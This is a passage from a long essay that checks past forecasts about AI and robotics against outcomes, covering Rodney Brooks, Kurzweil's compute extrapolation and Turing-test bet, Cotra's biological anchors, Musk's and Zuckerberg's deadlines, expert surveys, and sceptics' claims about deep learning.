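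At the end of July 2026 he announced that his yearly posts would no longer include the long tables, because few of the remaining dates were close. He also settled seven predictions before their time, five of them about cars and robots. All five were NET dates in 2027 or 2028, and he marked all five as right:

- driverless taxis in fifty cities
- a city that closes a large area to human drivers
- electric cars at 30% of US sales
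- robots that physically help the elderly
- robots that deliver packages to inside the front door

These calls will probably prove correct. Brooks argued that neither kind of robot had made visible progress in more than eight years, and that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 alone. Waymo beat his estimate within three months, reaching 15 cities by October 2026, but it would still have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027. Brooks had little reason to make these calls early, particularly since his project is to hold forecasters to their dates.

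Sixteen dates for cars and robots remain open. The most useful are the two deadlines, because Brooks will be wrong if the predicted events haven't happened by then. He expects a major city to close a substantial area to human drivers by 2031, though he already says this prediction is in "grave danger". He also expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available by 2040.

He has made five new predictions for the ten years from 2026, without separate dates. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", which will be hard to score without an agreed definition of "pathetic". Another is that Waymo and Amazon's company Zoox will determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that "No one else matters". This already looks doubtful, since Tesla now also runs taxis with no employee inside.

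## Forecasts from computing power: Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra

Brooks dated his predictions by looking at how long earlier technologies had taken to spread. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google since 2012, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when computers would be powerful enough, a method called hardware extrapolation. Kurzweil arrived at 2029 for a machine as intelligent as a person, and Cotra at about 2050 for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both dates are still ahead, but we can already check several of the numbers behind them.

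### How the method works

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a brain does, or how much it would take to train a machine with a brain's abilities.
2. Find out how much computation a project can afford today.
3. Project how fast that amount will grow as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger.
4. Read off the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

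Suppose the training would take 10³⁰ operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros), and the biggest project of 2020 could afford 10²⁴. The training would need a million times more operations, which is about 20 doublings. If the affordable amount doubles every year, the training becomes affordable in 2040.

The first step is mostly guesswork, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But ten times more computation is only 3.3 more doublings, so how much the error matters depends on how fast computing grows:

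| The affordable amount doubles every | Date | Date if the task needs 10 times more | Date if it needs 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 1 year | 2040 | 2043 | 2050 |
| 2 years | 2060 | 2067 | 2080 |

If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by ten years. If the forecast requires twenty doublings, and each takes two years instead of one, the date moves by twenty years. People who argue about this method tend to focus on the brain estimate, which is its strangest part, but an error in the growth rate can move the date further.

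### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil hardly changed his predicted date between 2014 and 2020. In 2014 he predicted that computers would reach human level by 2029 and be funny, romantic and loving, according to Futures Platform's *Human-like Computers By 2029?* In 2017, at the South by Southwest festival, he again gave 2029 as the year an AI would pass a valid Turing test. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

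Kurzweil explained the 2029 date in an interview with Science Friday. His chart of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys shows a 75-quadrillionfold increase over 81 years, or one doubling about every 17 months. "I figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second", he said, apparently meaning a trillion per dollar, and the chart reaches that level in 2029. Its latest point was 135 billion, which leaves three more doublings, or about four years.

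AI needs software as well as hardware, and Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that engineers would get the software by copying the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and databases of scans were doubling too, so he expected models of the brain to follow closely behind, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Instead, companies built language models that learned to converse by predicting text, which didn't require a map of the brain. If he turns out to be right about 2029, his hardware forecast will have held up even though engineers didn't get the software the way he expected.

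Even the hardware was late by Kurzweil's own earlier schedule. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would do 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that did 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. The comparison is a little harsh, since graphics cards built for neural networks did a good deal more per dollar. But if we accept it, the gap is about 11 doublings, and at the pace of Kurzweil's own chart his brain-sized computer would be about 15 years late.

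### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*).

Turing left most of the details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out. They are much stricter than a quick chat:

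- A committee of three picks three judges and three human contestants. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat, and they choose the third member together.
- Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

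The computer must pass both parts, and it may lie about its life story. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person could easily fail a round of the ranking through bad luck, because it would have to do as well as two of the three people.

Kurzweil has been strict about early claims of success. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Although a pass would have suited Kurzweil, he talked to the program himself, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

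The claims became much less dubious in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time.

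This is a pass by most readings of Turing's paper, but it doesn't settle the bet. A judge who has two hours instead of five minutes can return to an earlier answer, teach the other side a game, or see whether it gets bored. The 36% result also suggests that a model's ability to pass depends on someone preparing it to pose as a human. Companies mostly train their chatbots to say that they are AI, so whoever enters a model for Kurzweil will have to undo some of that training.

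Kurzweil's bet is still undecided, with three years left, but his chances look far better than they did in 2014. Winning might not prove his larger claim that machines will have reached human level by then, because a program could converse very well and still be unable to do many things that people do.

### 86% or 7%

Kurzweil's supporters often defend his 2029 date by pointing to his record. But people who have counted his hits disagree about as much as it is possible to disagree:

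| Who counted | Which predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| The count his supporters cite | 147 made since the 1990s | 86%, counting near misses |
| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia that one supporter cited as evidence | 7% |
| Volunteers from the forum LessWrong | His 1999 predictions for 2009 | About half |
| Volunteers from the same forum | His 1999 predictions for 2019, as 105 statements | 24% true or weakly true |

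The last count is the most careful. The organiser asked for volunteers before anyone had seen the results, and 34 people made 3,078 judgements. At least half of the judgements were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and 10% were "cannot decide". The volunteers all agreed on only five statements, which they judged false. Most of the five were about virtual reality, for example that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through people's glasses. The statement they judged most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

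Kurzweil's scores vary partly because he wrote in paragraphs, and scorers have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. If a paragraph makes three claims and two come true, a scorer can record two hits out of three, one "weakly true" or one miss. One reader, who counted a prediction as true only if every part was true, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10% to 20% and said that it would have been higher if scored sentence by sentence.

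Ambiguous grammar also makes Kurzweil's predictions hard to score. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of his predictions for 2009, pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. When Kurzweil writes that computers are embedded in walls, furniture and clothing, a generous scorer could accept a single smart jacket as evidence for the clothing part, while a strict scorer would require many.

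The people doing the counting also have different interests. Peter Diamandis, who publicised the 86% figure, founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that such enterprises depend on Kurzweil's credibility. I wouldn't treat Luu's 7% as the true figure either, since it comes from one strict reader and one list. The volunteers' result of about a quarter for 2019 seems the most trustworthy.

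Luu's more interesting criticism is that Kurzweil extends rising curves without studying why they rose. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which can't go on forever. Kurzweil also thought that computer performance was growing faster than exponentially. Luu says chip engineers at the time so widely expected the opposite that undergraduates learned about it in class.

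This criticism applies more strongly to the predictions about health and virtual reality than to the one about 2029. Computing per dollar has followed roughly a straight line on Kurzweil's chart for decades, through several changes of technology. But he lacks a good argument that intelligence arrives when computing per dollar reaches a particular level.

### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

Kurzweil's chart shows how much computation a dollar buys, but a company can also get more computation by spending more. "AI and Compute", an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, measured how much computation the largest training runs had used since 2012. The amount had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

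OpenAI saw reasons for the trend to continue and concluded that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. It didn't say what these systems would do or when, so there is no dated prediction to score. Readers could easily extend the trend themselves, but doing so soon led to absurd training costs. Computing power that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If chips improve by 35% to 60% a year, spending has to grow seven- or eightfold a year to keep up, and the cost of a $10 million training run rises to about $200 billion or more within five years.

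The trend did break, and it may have been breaking when OpenAI published it, according to *Grokking Bioanchors* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. At OpenAI's rate, the largest models of early 2025 would have used around 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that only about ten models would have passed even 10²⁶ operations by 2026.

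Training computation has still grown extremely fast, by a factor of four to five a year, which means it doubles every five or six months. OpenAI was wrong about the rate, and anyone who relied on its figure for more than a year or two would have been badly wrong about the amount. But it was right on the most important point, that companies would pay for far more computing than cheaper chips alone could provide.

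### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra combined these ideas in a long draft report in September 2020. She released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she asked people not to share the charts widely because the estimates were "very much in flux". People did so anyway, and the report became the best-known AI forecast of its time.

Cotra asked when a project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies, once running, would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a narrower question than when we will have human-level AI. A project must be able to afford the computation before it can build the model, so her dates are, if anything, a bit early for the model's arrival.

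Nobody knows how much computation such a model needs, so Cotra made several estimates, each based on something in biology, and weighted them. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
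| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with weeks to decades at a time | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
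| None of these | More than all the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

A network learns by making small changes to itself and keeping those that help. The "horizon" is the time it takes to tell whether a change helped. That is almost immediate when the network is learning to predict the next word, but may be months when it is learning to run a research project. A longer horizon requires more computation for each lesson, so the three neural network anchors differ by a factor of 100,000 from first to last. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest uncertainty.

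She then projected what people could afford:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years or so, up to a limit.
- **Prices.** The cost of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- **Spending.** Budgets jump until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

Combining the two halves, Cotra estimated an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

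Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough, not that computers had improved faster than she expected. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought the model only needed to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems would quickly do the rest. She also put more weight on the short horizon because programming gives fast feedback.

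The new numbers were rough. A reader noticed that they implied a chance of nearly 4% a year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that this might be reasonable, since spending couldn't keep rising so steeply once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. When others questioned her 10% chance by 2026, she said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but that such intuitions changed from day to day. She has since moved her median to 2031 or 2032, though for an easier milestone than the one in her report.

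### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's forecast is pending and will be for a long time. But she published her inputs, so people can check them without waiting for 2050. Scott Alexander did this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), with measurements from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | What Cotra's model expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
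| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures, which Alexander gives. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall comes from algorithms.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithms and had spent less time on them than on any other part of her forecast. Her main source compared six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years.

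That adjustment went the wrong way, but it accounts for only part of the error. If she had used the 16 months unchanged, she would have expected growth of 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. Alexander's explanation is that by 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the old image test but still had a lot to find at the frontier.

Cotra's spending forecast is harder to judge. Alexander counts it as a success, and she correctly predicted that companies would spend heavily on huge training runs, which was not a common opinion in 2020. But she expected spending growth to slow to about 1.4 times a year after 2025, and Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, puts the recent rate at about 2.5 times. If that rate continues for even a few more years, spending will be her second large error.

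The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor differ by a factor of 10¹¹. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply growth of about 2.5 times a year, which would close that gap in 2048. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in 2040, and 10.7 times a year in 2031. This calculation leaves out her limits on each trend, but it shows that she could have kept her strangest guesses about brains and still reached a date around 2030 by assuming faster growth.

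Alexander concludes that correcting Cotra's figures for algorithms alone would have brought her forecast very close to current opinion. This seems a little too generous. He relies on Crox, who updated a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's. Updating the figures for both computation and algorithms moved Davidson's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached about 2030 only by also guessing that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research.

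### Whether the anchors meant anything

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) takes the harsher view that the method itself failed, not just one parameter. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the truth. Its main example is the evolution anchor, for which Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The amount of computation those animals did has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to train an AI.

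Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the model gives nearly the same date with only the plausible middle ones. That is true, but it is a weak defence, because if the extreme anchors can be removed without changing the date, they weren't providing any evidence for it.

Cotra's comparison of brains and machines has a similar problem. She guessed that a machine of 2020 would be about 300 times less efficient than a brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a point from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They provide almost no information about the algorithms of 2020, which she was trying to measure.

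The lifetime anchor can arguably be tested already. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in early 2025 was equivalent to one trained with about 10²⁸ in 2020, which is this anchor's median. AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, so its apparent failure counts slightly in her favour. The other anchors remain untested, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI needs until somebody has built it.

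The critics also say that progress didn't come only from bigger training runs. Since 2024 companies have greatly improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure the same critique quotes, that GPT-5 used about half as much training computation as GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this is too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten. He is probably right about the date, but anyone who tracked only training computation would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

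Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected Cotra's approach from the start. He expected AI sooner because he thought that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. According to the critique, he was right and she was wrong. He deserves credit for expecting AI sooner than she did, but he declined to name a year, so nobody could have found a mistake in his forecast the way Alexander found one in Cotra's.

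A fairer complaint is that she was overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that her model used single values for the halving times instead of ranges. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress, from her own guess up to a threefold improvement a year, she would have given the years before 2030 a probability much higher than 8%.

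### What computing power cannot date

Forecasters who extrapolated from hardware were right about one important thing, that scale would matter, at a time when the median answer in the 2016 survey put high-level machine intelligence in 2061. Sarma and colleagues agree that trends in computing are informative, because they follow from the economics of making chips and the bets of people with money at stake. They also warn that nobody independent has properly tested the models built on those trends, even though governments and investors now rely on these models.

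The method produces one number for everything a brain can do, so it can't be used to predict which abilities machines will gain first. It gives no way to foresee that a machine will prove famous theorems while robots are still bad at laundry, because a brain does roughly the same number of operations per second whether it is folding a shirt or proving a theorem. Kurzweil had to guess which products would come with the hardware, and most of his guesses for 2019 were wrong.

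Forecasting from computing power is no better at predicting when products will arrive. In August 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra wrote that she was somewhat surprised not to have seen "more vigorous commercialization of language models". She took this as some evidence that the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or that turning a capable model into something people would pay for was harder than she had believed.

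## Dates for human-level AI, and claims that it was far off

Kurzweil and Cotra published the calculations behind their dates for human-level AI. Most others who made predictions from 2014 to 2020 relied on expert intuition, and their dates range from the mid-2020s to 2200. Sceptics often gave no date, but some named specific things they said deep learning could not do, and those claims are easier to check than a date in the next century.

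The shortest forecasts have mostly fallen due:

| Who | When | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | November 2014 | A risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" | November 2019, or 2024 "at most" | Cannot be scored |
| Mark Zuckerberg | April 2016 | Computers better than people at seeing, hearing and language | April 2026 | Right on speech, arguably right on language, too early on vision |
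| 37% of those polled at a conference | 2018 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | 2028 | Pending |
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Too early |

### Musk's five years

In November 2014 Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists. He wrote that AI, excluding narrow AI built for a single task, was progressing faster than anyone without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could know. He saw a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared, but a forum post, *Musk on AGI timeframes*, preserves the text. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed he wrote it and said he had meant to email it to the site's founder, not publish it.

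Nobody can score a forecast of a risk, because a risk can be real even if nothing happens. In the same comment, Musk worried about superintelligent programs escaping onto the internet. If he meant that event, he was too early, since it hadn't happened by November 2024. Given the story about the email, he probably believed his warning, because a private warning about AI, unlike his dates for self-driving cars, couldn't help him sell anything.

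In a July 2020 interview with the columnist Maureen Dowd, reprinted by The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, Musk said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this didn't mean everything would go to hell, only that "things get unstable or weird". OpenAI's GPT-5 came out just after his deadline and still did far worse than radiologists on hard cases. The signed error is at least +1 year, because even the best models of late 2026 are unreliable on some questions that most people find easy. His prediction that things would get unstable or weird has held up better, but it is too vague to score.

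Musk has kept making such forecasts. In April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and AI smarter than every human within five years, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2026 he gave five years again, this time for AI that may surpass all human intelligence combined, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. The later five-year forecast makes a stronger claim than the earlier one, but someone who always predicts an event within five years will eventually be right if it ever happens, and will deserve little credit for it.

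### Zuckerberg and the human senses

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a much more careful forecast, after a rash first version. In November 2015 he said the company's goals for the next five to ten years included beating people at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition", as quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015). On Facebook's April 2016 earnings call he dropped general cognition, telling analysts he thought it was "possible" for computers to become better than people at seeing, hearing and language in five to ten years. He added that this wouldn't mean the computers were thinking. BigDATAwire (2016) calculated his time frame as 2021 to 2026.

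He was right about hearing if he meant speech recognition, since programs could transcribe accented speech in a noisy room by 2022. Whether he was right about language depends on which people he meant, but the models of early 2026 wrote better than most people on most subjects.

Zuckerberg's date was too early for vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, and 73% of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception. That was seven months after his deadline. Programs had beaten a human tester at labelling a standard set of photographs in 2015. If that result counted, his forecast was already true when he made it, yet he told the analysts that Facebook's systems could not yet understand what was in a photo.

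### Who answers a poll

The most optimistic group forecast of these years came from a 2018 conference on human-level AI. Brooks was amazed that 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years. Another 28% said 20 years, and 2% said never, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). People who attend such a conference usually already think human-level AI is worth their time.

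For an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people at conferences on general AI, but 2050 among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Only 29 of those 100 replied, so the second figure may also be skewed by who chose to respond.

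Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that surveys like this one asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the field's main American association, AAAI, poll 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI. They answered a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science and social skills. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for the 80 fellows who replied, from which the numbers of people follow:

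| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

All 80 were right that there would be no superintelligence by March 2026, but that was easy to predict in 2016. It is too early to judge the other answers.

Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he concluded that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that he hadn't asked the experts about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was worried. They also pointed out that the same results could have carried the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

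Dafoe and Russell's argument is stronger than Etzioni's. The poll let people choose only one period, so someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would someone who saw a 1% chance. The results are also consistent with the survey Etzioni was trying to refute. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after human-level AI. Most people with those views would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

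### Eighteen guesses in Martin Ford's book

For a book of interviews with leading figures in AI, the writer Martin Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked 23 people for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined to answer. The other 18 gave these dates:

| Date | Guesses |
|---|---|
| 2029 to 2040 | 4 |
| 2068 | 3 |
| 2080 to 2098 | 4 |
| 2118 | 3 |
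| 2168 to 2200 | 4 |

The mean date is 2099 and the median is 2093. Only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print their names beside their dates, which were the earliest (2029) and the latest (2200). Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and said that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). That prediction is hard to score, because the AI of 2026 can prove theorems, which no mouse can do, but is far worse than a mouse at getting around a cluttered house.

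These people knew the field extremely well, but their dates look no more calculated than those in the 2016 survey. Sixteen of the 18 guesses are a multiple of ten years from 2018 or a year ending in zero, and the exceptions are Kurzweil's 2029 and another person's 2036. Three people said 50 years and three said 100. Nobody gave a date between 2041 and 2067, which would be odd if each of them had estimated how long the remaining problems would take. Ford noticed that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050, and called his own survey "very informal".

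A better answer in the book comes from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a well-known critic of deep learning. He refused to give a single date and instead said 2030 "if we're phenomenally lucky", more likely 2050, and 2130 in the worst case. Such a wide range will be hard to refute, but he admitted to Ford that even those figures could be wrong.

Marcus also told Ford that a driverless car that could pick you up anywhere and take you wherever you liked was "at least a decade away, and probably more". Waymo was running such a service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, so his signed error is about −4 years. His explanation was mostly about Manhattan and Mumbai, where driving is more chaotic. If he meant only cities like those, the date he gave has not yet arrived. He thought a car in such places would need to reason much as a human-level AI does, which is why his two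 dates were close together.

### What Marcus said deep learning couldn't do

In January 2018 Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten problems with the method. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2017, and later progress can't make them false. But he went further in places. He wrote that deep learning might be "approaching a wall" and that common-sense reasoning was essentially outside its scope. Those are predictions, though without dates. (Brooks at least set a deadline, 2020, for the press to start declaring the era of deep learning over.)

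His reasoning came partly from an experiment he had done in 1997:

1. He trained small neural networks to copy a number, so that an input of 12 should give an output of 12.
2. He wrote the numbers in binary, as a row of ones and zeros, and trained the networks only on even numbers.
3. The networks learned to copy those, and also some even numbers they had never seen.
4. They failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

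Even numbers in binary always end in zero, so the networks had learned that the last digit is always zero. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and that deep learning in 2017 had the same weakness.

He gave examples of what this weakness ruled out, which can be tried on the chatbots of 2025 and 2026:

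| Marcus's example | What he thought was missing | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21. Do you have one? | A way to learn a concept from a definition | Chatbots can do this |
| Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Common sense | Chatbots can do this |
| If you stick a pin into a carrot, which of them gets a hole? | Common sense | Chatbots can do this |
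| Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave"? | A grasp of sentence structure | Chatbots can do this |
| How do you free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle? | "No training set will tell us that" | Chatbots give sensible advice |

The first of these was soon proved wrong. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that the model used invented words in sensible sentences when given their definitions. He was also wrong about the bicycle example, because the training data did include that information. People have written a great deal about bicycles on the internet, and language models learned from it.

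These examples alone are no longer a fair test, because Marcus's paper is on the internet and was probably in the models' training data. But chatbots answer millions of similar questions that nobody has published.

Marcus could argue that language models never learned to go beyond their training examples, and that companies just added examples until they covered almost all everyday questions. That reasonably explains the salad and the carrot, but it explains the mathematics of 2026 much less well, because models had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from.

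He also argued that deep learning would need other techniques to reach human-level AI, and he has a better case here. Claude wrote the Riemann proof, but an ordinary rule-following program checked it. One can call this the kind of hybrid he recommended, or a neural network that did the creative work and had a program check it. Both descriptions are accurate, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

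In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. In one test, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Current chatbots correctly identify the mixture as harmless. Marcus and Davis's broader conclusion, that such a model is not a reliable interpreter of the world, has held up better than this example.

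### Hofstadter on translation

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, criticised machine translation in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a January 2018 essay for The Atlantic. He gave Google Translate a sentence about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. A human translator would add a word or two to make this clear.

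Hofstadter believed that machines would translate admirably only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, and he thought this was extremely far away. His forecast can't be scored because he gave no date, but chatbots now translate sentences like his easily. Either they have acquired something like ideas and experiences, which few people would have expected by now, or good translation of ordinary prose never required them. His claim looks doubtful either way, though he could still defend it for novels and poems. In a 2023 interview, he said that the progress of language models had shaken some of his core beliefs.

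### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni published a list of warning signs that human-level AI was getting close, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises the list. It has no dates, but it is useful because a sceptic wrote down in advance what would change his mind:

- **Limited versions of the Turing test.** One example is the Winograd schema, a question such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." This canary was nearly dead when he wrote. Researchers at his own institute had reported a program that got about 90% of the original questions right in 2019.
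- **Fully self-driving cars.** Waymo carries passengers in 15 cities without a driver, but with remote staff to help.
- **AI doctors.** Programs now beat most radiologists at reading abdominal scans, but no program does a doctor's whole job.
- **Machines that formulate their own learning problems.** AI does a lot of the work in AI research, but people still choose most of the questions.

One of the four signs has clearly appeared, and the other three have partly appeared. Etzioni also thought that by the time a machine passed the Turing test, it would be too late for a warning. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the test in 2025, and civilisation has not collapsed since.

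This could mean that human-level AI is close, as Etzioni's list implies, or that he chose the wrong signs. He presumably picked tasks that seemed to need general intelligence, but programs learned to answer Winograd schemas while still very bad at most other things. Respondents to the 2016 survey made much the same mistake.

### Which failures persist

The sceptics were right that AI would remain unreliable in ways that people aren't. Models that can do extremely hard mathematics still get some easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues made an exam of 544 easy questions, developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

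In 2018, Marcus described a more extreme case of this problem. Researchers had added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. The two tests can't be compared closely, but the problem looks much smaller now, though it hasn't gone away.

AI models are also still weak at vision. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The general-purpose models that rarely found disease on scans had a similar weakness. This is also evidence against Andrew Ng's 2016 claim that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus replied that machines couldn't do many such tasks, and he is still partly right about vision.

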